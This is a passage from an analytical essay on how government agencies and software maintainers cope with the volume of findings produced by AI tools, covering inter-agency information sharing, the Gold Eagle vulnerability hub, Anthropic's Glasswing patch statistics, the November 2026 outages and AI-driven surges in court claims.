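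André Spicer, a professor of organizational behavior, told Zillman that it would "end in tragedy". He expected managers to burn out and the loudest people to take up most of their attention. He said that, according to research, the right number is about seven people per manager, though expert groups such as software engineers can work with flatter structures. He added that office computers led companies to remove middle managers in the 1980s and 1990s, but their numbers grew again as companies became more complex.

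Meta soon began to retreat. To improve morale, it proposed capping managers at about 20 direct reports, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*. Citing a Business Insider story, Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, reports that in September Meta was asking some employees in the division whether they wanted to become managers again, and calls this a partial reversal of the company's wider effort to remove management layers. But the cap was only a proposal and the return to management was voluntary, so these steps do not show that Meta fully reversed the 50-to-1 ratio.

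This case also doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio. Meta had moved about 7,000 employees into the division, many of them unwillingly, and had cut about 8,000 jobs across the company. The work was reportedly dull, and morale might have collapsed even with ten people per manager. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then canceled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had expected.

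The ratio doesn't carry over directly to tools either. Engineers bring managers problems that software doesn't have, such as a quarrel with a colleague or a disappointing salary. But one tool can produce more work for its supervisor in a morning than an engineer does in a month.

### Tools or exceptions?

If each problem a tool refers takes an official half an hour, 1,000 tools that each refer one problem a month create about 24 hours of work per working day, from about 48 referrals. Four people can handle that. Five tools that each refer 50 problems a day create 125 hours of work from 250 referrals, which requires 21 people. The larger portfolio therefore needs about a fifth as many supervisors, despite having 200 times as many tools.

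How much a government can direct therefore depends on the rate of exceptions and the time each one takes. The number of tools matters mainly because it affects that rate. If tools work independently, doubling their number doubles the exceptions, but if they interact, the total can grow much faster, as Graicunas's count suggests.

Suppose each of 40 tools refers one problem of its own a day, and each pair of tools creates a conflict once every 20 days. The 780 pairs add 39 problems a day, for a total of 79. With 80 tools there are 3,160 pairs, and the total rises to 238. Doubling the number of tools roughly triples the work, even if each tool is as reliable as before.

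Many of these conflicts also fall outside any one supervisor's authority. If four supervisors direct ten tools each, 600 of the 780 pairs, or 77%, involve tools with different supervisors. With two supervisors and 20 tools each, the share is 51%. Putting the tools that interact most under the same supervisor would let supervisors settle more of the conflicts themselves, provided the tools belong to the same agency.

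## Do the boundaries between agencies block the use of what the tools find?

When two tools belong to different agencies, often nobody below the head of government has authority over both. A health ministry that forecasts an outbreak at a port can give orders to its own vaccine designers, but it has to persuade the border agency. Obstacles to using the forecast may include a legal restriction, a secrecy rule, an incompatible database, a dispute over who pays, or the need for another office's consent. AI can greatly reduce some of these obstacles, but others remain until a legislature or a common superior acts.

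### Where the friction comes from

Laws give agencies separate powers and limit what they can tell each other. In the United States, section 6103 of the tax code forbids tax officials to share information from tax returns except for purposes that Congress has listed. If tax investigators using a fraud tool find that a company is also cheating a housing program, they can tell the housing department only if the case fits one of those purposes. An AI system could find the right purpose and draft the paperwork in minutes, but neither it nor a president can add to the list. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to give designated officials access to unclassified records across the government, but only as far as existing law allowed, so the tax rule stayed in force.

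Secrecy rules limit who may read a finding, even among officials who could act on it. If a navy tool locates a submarine, sharing the location may reveal how good the navy's sensors are, so the coast guard may get a vague warning or none. AI can rewrite thousands of findings a day to leave out their sources, but an official with authority over the secret still has to approve each release, or approve a rule that lets the software release certain kinds of finding on its own. Combining tools can also create new secrets. Under US classification rules, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something the separate facts don't, and governments combine tools largely to learn such things.

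AI probably helps most with incompatible data. The health ministry may count cases by clinic and week, while the border agency counts travelers by port and day. If twelve tools all exchange outputs directly with one another, someone has to build an interface for each pair, or 66 in total. Linking them through a hub requires only 12. If each interface takes 20 days of staff time, direct links take 1,320 days and a hub takes 240. Adding a thirteenth tool requires 12 more interfaces with direct links and one more with a hub.

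If AI cut the work to two days per interface, all 66 would take 132 days, less than the hub takes without AI. A government could then let its agencies connect directly. But some connections also need a written agreement. US agencies, for example, need one before they use many kinds of computer matching to decide who gets federal benefits. If all 66 connections needed an agreement and lawyers spent ten days negotiating each one, the total would be 792 days, including 660 days of negotiation that AI can assist but not conclude.

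Separate budgets cause trouble when one agency pays and another benefits. Suppose it costs the health ministry $2 million a year to adapt its forecast for the border agency, which saves $5 million by using it. The country gains $3 million a year, but the ministry loses $2 million. If AI reduces the cost to $50,000, the ministry may do the work as a favor. Otherwise a budget office or a minister has to move money to the ministry.

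Making information easier to share won't help if an agency gains by being the only one that has it. Officials within one agency can have rival goals too, but they share a superior who can settle their disputes. Agencies cooperate more easily when they have a common enemy. In *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration*, Bracken (2026) reports that technology leaders at the Treasury, the federal deposit insurer and the Export-Import Bank's watchdog say working together has helped them stay ahead of fraudsters. They were describing their own work, but each of them plausibly gains when another catches a fraudster.

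The last source of friction is the need for other offices to clear a proposal. AI can predict an office's objections, correct the proposal before it goes out and prepare replies to the objections. A superior can set a deadline for the office to respond or treat its silence as consent. But if a statute gives the office a veto, only the legislature can remove that veto.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

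The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky showed in *Implementation* (1973) how the need for many approvals can defeat a program that nobody opposes. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, to create jobs for unemployed residents. Three years later, it had spent only about $3 million. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points and 70 separate agreements that participants had to reach.

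They explained this by multiplying probabilities. If a program needs ten independent clearances and each is 95% likely, it has only a 60% chance of getting them all (0.95^10). If it needs 70, the chance falls below 3%. Even if each clearance is 99% likely, the chance of getting all 70 is slightly less than even.

By this reasoning almost no complicated program would succeed, yet many do. In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen argued that multiplying the odds of each clearance rests on unrealistic assumptions. Officials can try again after a refusal, and they can bundle several clearances into one negotiation. The clearances also aren't independent, since an office is more likely to agree once others have.

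| Ten clearances | Each 95% likely | Each 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, one try each | 60% | 11% |
| Separate, up to two tries each | 98% | 66% |
| Bundled into two negotiations | 90% | 64% |
| Bundled into one negotiation | 95% | 80% |

The table assumes that a bundle is as likely to succeed as a single clearance, which is optimistic if the offices want different things. It also assumes that a second try has the same chance as the first, which is reasonable if an office refused because a form was incomplete or the right person was away, but not if it refused because the law forbids the plan. If each of ten offices has a 1% chance of a permanent objection, no number of tries can raise the overall chance of success above about 90%.

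Bowen's reply is convincing about failure, but the delay remains. Suppose a proposal needs ten clearances, one after another, and each attempt takes a week and succeeds 95% of the time. Officials who retry after each failure need 10.5 weeks on average. If all ten offices review the proposal at the same time, the average falls to about 1.4 weeks, provided no office makes a change that requires the others to review it again. AI can help by showing each office what has changed since it last agreed.

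### What the 9/11 Commission found

The best-known failure to share information between agencies came before the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the bipartisan 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and learned that he had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA didn't ask for either man to be put on a watch list until late August 2001. Both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

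By then the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was looking for Mihdhar, but an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator in New York that he couldn't join the search. She believed the "wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases, prohibited it. The Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules and that everyone involved was confused about them.

An AI tool with access to both agencies' files could have matched the names quickly, and the analyst could have used another to check what the rules permitted. But someone would first have had to give the matching tool access to the CIA's files. Matching the names also wouldn't have put anyone in charge. The Commission compared the agencies to specialists in a hospital who order tests and prescribe medicines with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

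Some of the clues were within a single agency, the FBI. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned about extremists training at flight schools, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who later pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda. Nobody at the FBI connected the two before the September 11 attacks, so the boundary between agencies was only part of the problem. The 9/11 Commission also blamed a failure of imagination, much as the foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor did.

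The reforms changed laws, information systems and oversight. In October 2001 Congress made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, and in 2002 a special appeals court removed most of the remaining legal barriers between them. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found nine agencies keeping twelve separate watch lists. The government then created the Terrorist Screening Center to combine them, replacing up to 66 connections between pairs of lists with one hub. In 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies and gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies work together.

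Two later events show the limits of sharing more. On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, a month after his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him. A White House review found that agencies had shared the information but analysts hadn't put it together. Removing the boundary had made the findings available but hadn't given anyone the time or insight to combine them. AI could now combine such findings far better. In 2010 an Army analyst, Chelsea Manning, copied more than 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that many agencies used and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department responded by cutting the network's access to its cables.

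### Gold Eagle, a hub for software flaws

In 2026 AI tools were finding software flaws faster than people could repair them, and in June President Trump ordered the government to set up a clearinghouse for these flaws, later named Gold Eagle. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, it brings together the Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA breaks and protects codes, and CISA helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses Gold Eagle.

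The government promised that Gold Eagle would coordinate searches for flaws, confirm which are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute them. Gold Eagle can't order a company to repair anything. When it launched on July 14, the administration hadn't specified who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

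*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a tool, presented by CISA and the Treasury, that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate them. This is the part of the problem that AI handles best. But Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated" because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. He saw more value in the government telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them.

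Reports enter through VINCE, a system that belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. AI sorts and ranks them, and analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center then take over. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the center didn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A hub can therefore turn a coordination problem into a shortage of review capacity, like the one at the invented agency. Moussouris also warned that a database of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers, who could steal from one place what they would otherwise have to collect from more than a thousand projects and companies.

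The Treasury has close ties with large banks, which were among the first companies to use Anthropic's flaw-finding model Mythos. But Moussouris said that coordinating repairs was not the Treasury's mission, and that it lacked the relationships with researchers that CISA and the CERT center had built over decades. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws. He wanted the government to restore the staff and partnerships that CISA had lost under Trump rather than build something new.

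Companies also have legal reasons not to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. One of the main US bank regulators is a bureau of the Treasury, so a bank might reasonably worry about who else there would read its report. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that persuading companies to take part could be one of the biggest challenges (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). Congress could address this obstacle, which better software won't remove, by protecting companies from lawsuits over what they report, or the Treasury could bind itself not to pass reports to regulators.

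Industry has also built rival hubs. IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and Chainguard has Athena. To avoid duplicating work, these three and Gold Eagle need six connections, one between each pair. Lorenc hoped the hubs would cooperate and expected a flowchart for each flaw showing whom to tell and in what order.

Little public information about Gold Eagle has appeared since August. On August 14 CISA said in a fact sheet that it was helping to run Gold Eagle. That month CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of flaws, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. By early December the government did not appear to have published any count of the flaws that Gold Eagle had confirmed or helped to repair. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether Gold Eagle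 had helped.

The agencies around Gold Eagle have also been unsettled. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that in late November the White House was reorganizing its cyber policy and operations after a change of leaders, and that a cyber incident, possibly a hack, had affected systems at the Treasury's own financial crimes unit. A company deciding whether to send the Treasury its secrets would probably consider both events, though neither shows that Gold Eagle has failed.

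### Findings that few people may see

Secrecy can severely limit how many people are allowed to work on a finding. Suppose 100 of the invented agency's 2,000 daily findings are secret, and only five of its 100 reviewers have the right clearance. Those five can check 60 of them a day, and the other 95 reviewers can't help even if they have time.

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

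Accounts differ on whether all the companies paused. VandeHei wrote that this was unclear. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause, but said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026).

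The argument for secrecy is unusually strong here. Nobody can repair all the world's encryption in a week, and anyone could use a published attack in the meantime. But secrecy also keeps the results from mathematicians who could check them and engineers who have to replace the vulnerable systems.

The NSA dealt with part of this problem by telling people what to do without telling them exactly why. On December 2 it publicly advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that the weaknesses don't affect. Engineers can follow that advice without seeing the mathematics, and one instruction can reach millions of people. This is an extreme form of Simon's condensing. But readers can't judge how urgent the advice is, so they have to trust the NSA.

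Secrecy may not last either. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could do the same. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering going further, with mandatory security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, but VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the most advanced models. Commerce may therefore have the customary authority without the staff who understand the findings. AI could help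 Commerce's staff understand them, but only if the rules let those staff see the findings.

### How slowly agencies adopt AI

The number of AI uses listed by US agencies rose steeply from 2024 to 2025, when it reached 3,611. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in July 2025 that generative AI uses at eleven agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. But only about half of the uses listed for 2025 had reached a pilot or deployment, and some people point to slow adoption as evidence that government can't use what AI offers. Officials told the GAO that existing federal policies, limited budgets and a lack of technical resources made adoption harder.

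Most of these obstacles would exist even if each agency worked alone, so the adoption figures are weak evidence about boundaries. The figures also don't measure how often one agency acts on another's findings, since an agency could use chatbots every day without sharing any useful results with other agencies.

Security approval is an exception, because agencies often repeat one another's work. Most agencies get AI through cloud services, and since 2011 the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has tried to let them reuse a single security review of each service. Suppose 20 agencies each spend 500 hours reviewing the same service, or 10,000 hours in total. A shared review of 1,000 hours, plus 50 hours at each agency for its own circumstances, would take 2,000. But agencies didn't always trust each other's reviews, and in 2022 Congress told them to presume that an existing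 FedRAMP approval was adequate. AI could shorten each agency's review, but that wouldn't give other agencies a reason to accept it.

### What central authority can remove

Governments can overcome much of this friction when they want to. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which put health officials and the military to work on Covid-19 vaccines under joint leadership. The program paid companies to start manufacturing their vaccines before testing had shown whether they worked. Vaccines had usually taken years to develop, but the Food and Drug Administration authorized the first two for Covid-19 that December.

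The program mostly removed waiting and financial risk. It kept the most important clearance, since the agency still reviewed the trial results and made its own decision. A government with superhuman vaccine tools could do this again, and the tools would shorten the remaining steps.

Federal authority weakened where the work passed to states, hospitals and pharmacies. The federal government could ship the COVID-19 vaccine, but they had to give the injections, and many had too little money and too few staff for the job. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then.

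The 2026 cases fit this pattern. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* dates the president's order to June 2. The White House launched Gold Eagle six weeks later, but its success depends on companies that the order doesn't bind. If Reuters' sources are right, the NSA got three of the world's leading AI companies to halt a line of research without a formal rule. Stopping work at three companies is much easier than getting thousands of organizations to repair their software.

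Removing the rules that slow agencies down can also do harm, because some of them protect people. Tax secrecy makes fraud harder to trace, but it stops a president from searching opponents' returns. A wartime leader who can waive all such rules will get more use out of the tools, for good or bad purposes. Other rules are only habits or misunderstandings, like the FBI analyst's reading of the wall, and a government loses nothing by dropping those.

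A head of government cannot treat everything as an emergency. Warp Speed worked partly because the president, the health department and the military all gave it priority. If just 5% of the portfolio's 780 pairs of tools lead to a dispute that someone above both agencies must settle, there will be 39 disputes. If the president's office can work on five at a time and each takes three months, it will need about two years to settle them all.

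## What happened when AI output outran the institutions receiving it

Because of AI, two groups of institutions received far more work in 2026 than they were set up to handle. Software maintainers received thousands of reports of security flaws, while courts and other public services received a surge of claims and letters. Both cases have recorded counts, which test the four views better than invented numbers do.

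### From candidate to patch

On April 7 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and often depend on volunteers to maintain it. Companies can repair their own products without announcing the flaws, so outsiders can follow only the open-source flaws from discovery to repair.

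The model first flags a possible flaw, called a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some candidates to maintainers without this review, often because the maintainers asked for them. In May, Anthropic (2026) began publishing the number of flaws at each stage, counting all severities.

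| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 times |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 3.4 times |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.5 times |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 4.0 times |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 2.9 times |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the same day in May, gives separate figures for the 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. Maintainers had received reports of 530 high or critical flaws and patched 75. Comparing those 75 patches with all 23,019 candidates would understate the repair rate.

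### How much of the gap was human capacity?

By November, maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of the candidates. About 28,400, or three quarters, had neither been through review nor gone straight to a maintainer. Reviewers had rejected 367. Another 4,147 had passed review but weren't among the reports sent, and 4,458 had reached maintainers who hadn't yet released a patch. (This assumes that no candidate took both routes.)

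Most of the gap therefore came from limited human capacity. Between the two dates, Anthropic's models produced about 91 candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27, so the backlog grew much as the invented agency's did. At that pace, the firms would need almost three years to review the candidates still waiting, even if the models found nothing more. Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says a lack of capacity has also delayed reports of flaws that people had already confirmed.

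Disclosure rules explain much less. Anthropic kept a flaw's details private for up to 90 days so that maintainers could fix it before attackers learned of it. This hid some progress from outsiders, but maintainers could still release a patch on the first day.

In May, so few reports had been patched partly because many were only weeks old. That explanation is weaker for November. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, 967 (61%) would still have had no patch more than five months later. Some of these needed no patch, because most of the May reports had gone out unreviewed and could include false alarms. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

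Critics count even fewer repairs. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, used the status of each entry in Anthropic's public ledger to count only 217, just 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's total of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. That broader count rose by about half in two months, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) quoted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

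Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates therefore doesn't show that other people were finding the flaws first, although VulnCheck also reads it that way. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence that delay wasted work.

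### What the maintainers received

By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to pacing reports to "what maintainers can actually absorb", but it also shortens the deadlines. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if they are high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. Users will hear sooner about flaws that attackers may also have found, but volunteer maintainers won't have more hours to fix them.

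Maintainers' workload did not fall as reports became more accurate. On one academic test, AI models went from finding under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers who used to receive mostly junk began to receive good reports, which left them with more repairs to make, as Naito had warned.

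In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026) writes that for each report, maintainers have to work out how much the flaw matters, whether the suggested fix works and whether it breaks something else. Even a flaw they consider trivial may already have a public listing with an alarming score, and users will complain until the maintainers fix it. Górny also suspects that some of the patching is making software worse.

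Anthropic uses Claude's severity ratings to decide what people should look at first, which is a form of condensing. In May, Claude rated 27% of its candidates high or critical. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. A high share from Claude is expected, because Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious. But the gap means that maintainers downgraded at least 44% of the reports Claude had marked high or critical.

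The opposite mistake, rating a serious flaw too low, is harder to measure because only about 150 of the 1,900 candidates that people had reviewed by May came from outside the high and critical group. A random audit of the low-rated candidates, like the invented agency's audit of rejected findings, would give an estimate of how often it happens.

In October Anthropic offered to let projects bypass the queue by joining its OSS Scanner, which sends them the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Cornelißen (2026) objects in *OSS Scanner* that the service solves Anthropic's problem by leaving maintainers to check the reports.

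The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports that objection. VulnCheck says that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess. About a quarter of the 25 assessed reports therefore described a real flaw, compared with 94% of the candidates that security firms reviewed. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the firms also count real bugs that a maintainer won't bother to fix, and one project can't show what is typical. Still, curl's volunteers had to investigate all 25 reports. Cornelißen reports that on October 26 curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity, citing an "avalanche", and now asks people to post them publicly.

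### Companies repaired much more

Companies that control their own code moved faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found with an older model two versions earlier. Anthropic also says that in three weeks its business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, about 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by then. Much like Galbraith's self-contained units, these customers could approve and install repairs themselves, and they paid people to do it.

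AI finds the flaws and drafts many of these repairs. Anthropic includes a suggested patch in its reports when it has one, which saves a maintainer from writing the patch, but the maintainer still has to check it.

The surge in publicly listed flaws went far beyond Glasswing. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13, and that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the flaws the firm sees to AI-assisted searching, but listings crediting Anthropic make up only about 0.5% of the 2026 total.

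The number of repairs also rose. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, a record at the time. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security group Cisco Talos counted 975 in September and 1,415 in October, compared with about 100 a month before June. Customers install many of these fixes together in one update, so the fourteenfold rise in fixes didn't mean fourteen times as much work for them.

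Institutions with money could also buy more capacity. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. For open-source software, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund. If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year, the fund would pay for 175 engineers for one year, or about one for every four of the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws.

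### Which repairs were urgent?

Attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws, a stable 1.4% according to VulnCheck figures that Cornelißen reports. Since disclosures doubled, a stable share means that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. But additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 37% over a year in which disclosures rose by 105%, according to Hinton. The lists differ in what they include, so it is unclear how much the danger grew.

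A bank doesn't need to rush every patch. Suppose it has 1,000 to install, attackers somewhere will exploit 14 of the flaws, and one in every 100 untested patches breaks a system. Installing all 1,000 immediately, without testing, would cause about ten failures. If the bank rushes only the 14 and tests the rest first, the rushed patches have about a 13% chance of causing any failures. But nobody knows in advance which 14 to rush, and the official list names a flaw only after attackers have used it. A bank that rushed 100 likely targets would expect one failure and might still miss a few of the 14.

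The flood may also subside. Hinton reports that Talos expects it to level off once AI has worked through old code, and Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linux creator Linus Torvalds sees signs of a peak, but they also quote a senior security officer at Anthropic who expects a "vulnerability tsunami" within months. If Torvalds is right, Naito's result about load that grows by a fixed percentage every year doesn't apply, because the stock of old flaws is finite. A temporary surge would justify hiring contractors, while permanent growth would call for changes in how people write software.

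### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

Between November 12 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and several others. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

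The details support Clayton's broad description better than Warner's explanation. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reviewed nine incidents and found explicit reports of vulnerability patching in only one, at the NSA. The FAA grounded flights nationwide after work on network equipment in Arkansas overloaded an older system. At the payroll software company Workday, a backup site wrote data into live databases by mistake. Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Either could involve a security patch, but neither company said so.

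The timing is also weak evidence of a common cause. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about failing services, usually records slightly more than one large US outage a week but recorded four that week. If large outages occurred at random, averaging 1.1 a week, four or more would fall in one week about once a year. The number over the previous 30 days was normal, and outages have generally become rarer since about 2022. But Downdetector flagged problems at 67 US services on November 17, compared with 16 on a typical day.

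The NSA's failure is the clearest case of harm from patching, and the only one that affected an intelligence agency. In October, the NSA urged users to install critical patches for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. In November, patches for PHP disrupted the agency's own classified network for three days. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). Unnamed sources told Matishak that the outage hadn't reduced the agency's support for the president's trip to Asia. The public accounts connect the failure to patching but not necessarily to haste, because they don't show whether the NSA skipped any tests.

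Throughput therefore rose severalfold, at least at large companies, but nobody can say what happened to the error rate without a count of failed patches. Gioino notes that no US agency publishes even a count of outages. Downdetector's figures suggest that patching hasn't made big public failures much more common, though they wouldn't include most problems on private networks like the NSA's.

### Claims and letters from the public

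Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and identified 2,288 public services where AI might have caused a surge in demand. The 84 possible cases they kept met three conditions: AI could plausibly have made applying easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases; in the other 26, only outside sources did. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. But the researchers argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but officials read the same news and may all have adopted the same explanation. The study could also miss cases, because officials can recognize a letter that sounds like AI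 but not a short online form that AI filled in.

The strongest figures come from Germany. Caseloads at some social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose 55% in 2025, and the courts attribute the rise largely to AI-generated claims. The claims also grew longer, with some letters running to more than 4,000 pages, a problem that limiting the number of claims per person would not solve. Across the 84 cases, 90% involved more complex requests and 60% involved a larger number of requests.

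Most of the damage so far has been moderate. Governments responded in just over half of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, nearly always for a single step such as sorting comments or detecting fake medical certificates. They made it harder to apply in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Japanese authorities blocked certain internet addresses from submitting to a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests.

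Such measures will probably stop most floods, but some of the people they turn away will have good claims. Suppose a court used to receive 1,000 claims a year and 400 succeeded. If claims rise by 55% and the success rate stays the same, another 220 people win money they are legally owed. A fee that brought the number of claims back to 1,000 would turn away about 220 rightful claimants, and more if the people it deterred were poorer and had stronger cases. The study found no evidence that AI had raised claimants' chances of winning, but it doesn't show that their chances had fallen either.

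Verifying each applicant's identity would let a government limit repeat claims without charging anyone. Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing this before a surge, because redesigning a service can take years.

### How these cases differ from a government's own tools

Glasswing used a general model for one task, finding software flaws. Maintainers could repair one flaw without considering thousands of others, so the project doesn't show whether officials could combine the results of forty tools. Many flaws are also quick to confirm, unlike strategic advice.

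A government that finds flaws in its own systems has one advantage: it could order repairs, move staff to where the backlog was worst and set its tools to produce fewer findings. Most of the recipients were companies and volunteers with no common superior, and not even Gold Eagle could order them to repair anything.

Courts don't have that last option, because the public sends the claims and the law often requires courts to answer them. A government is in a similar position when it receives AI output from citizens, companies or rivals, because it can't switch that output off. Many of the same reviewers would have to handle it alongside whatever the government's own tools produced.

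### How the four views did

The first view, that human review is a hard limit, predicted the backlog at Anthropic very well but the results less well, because patches grew four times as fast as candidates. The scarce resource also changed between checking and repair. Security firms had too few people to check the candidates, but once a report reached a volunteer, repairing the flaw was often the harder part.

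Mozilla and Microsoft are the best evidence for the second view, that organization can raise the limit, because they had the code, the staff and the authority to approve a repair. Using AI to sort reports helped less. It narrowed the list considerably, but maintainers disagreed with many of the AI's ratings, and sending unreviewed reports to curl mostly shifted the work of reviewing them to curl's maintainers.

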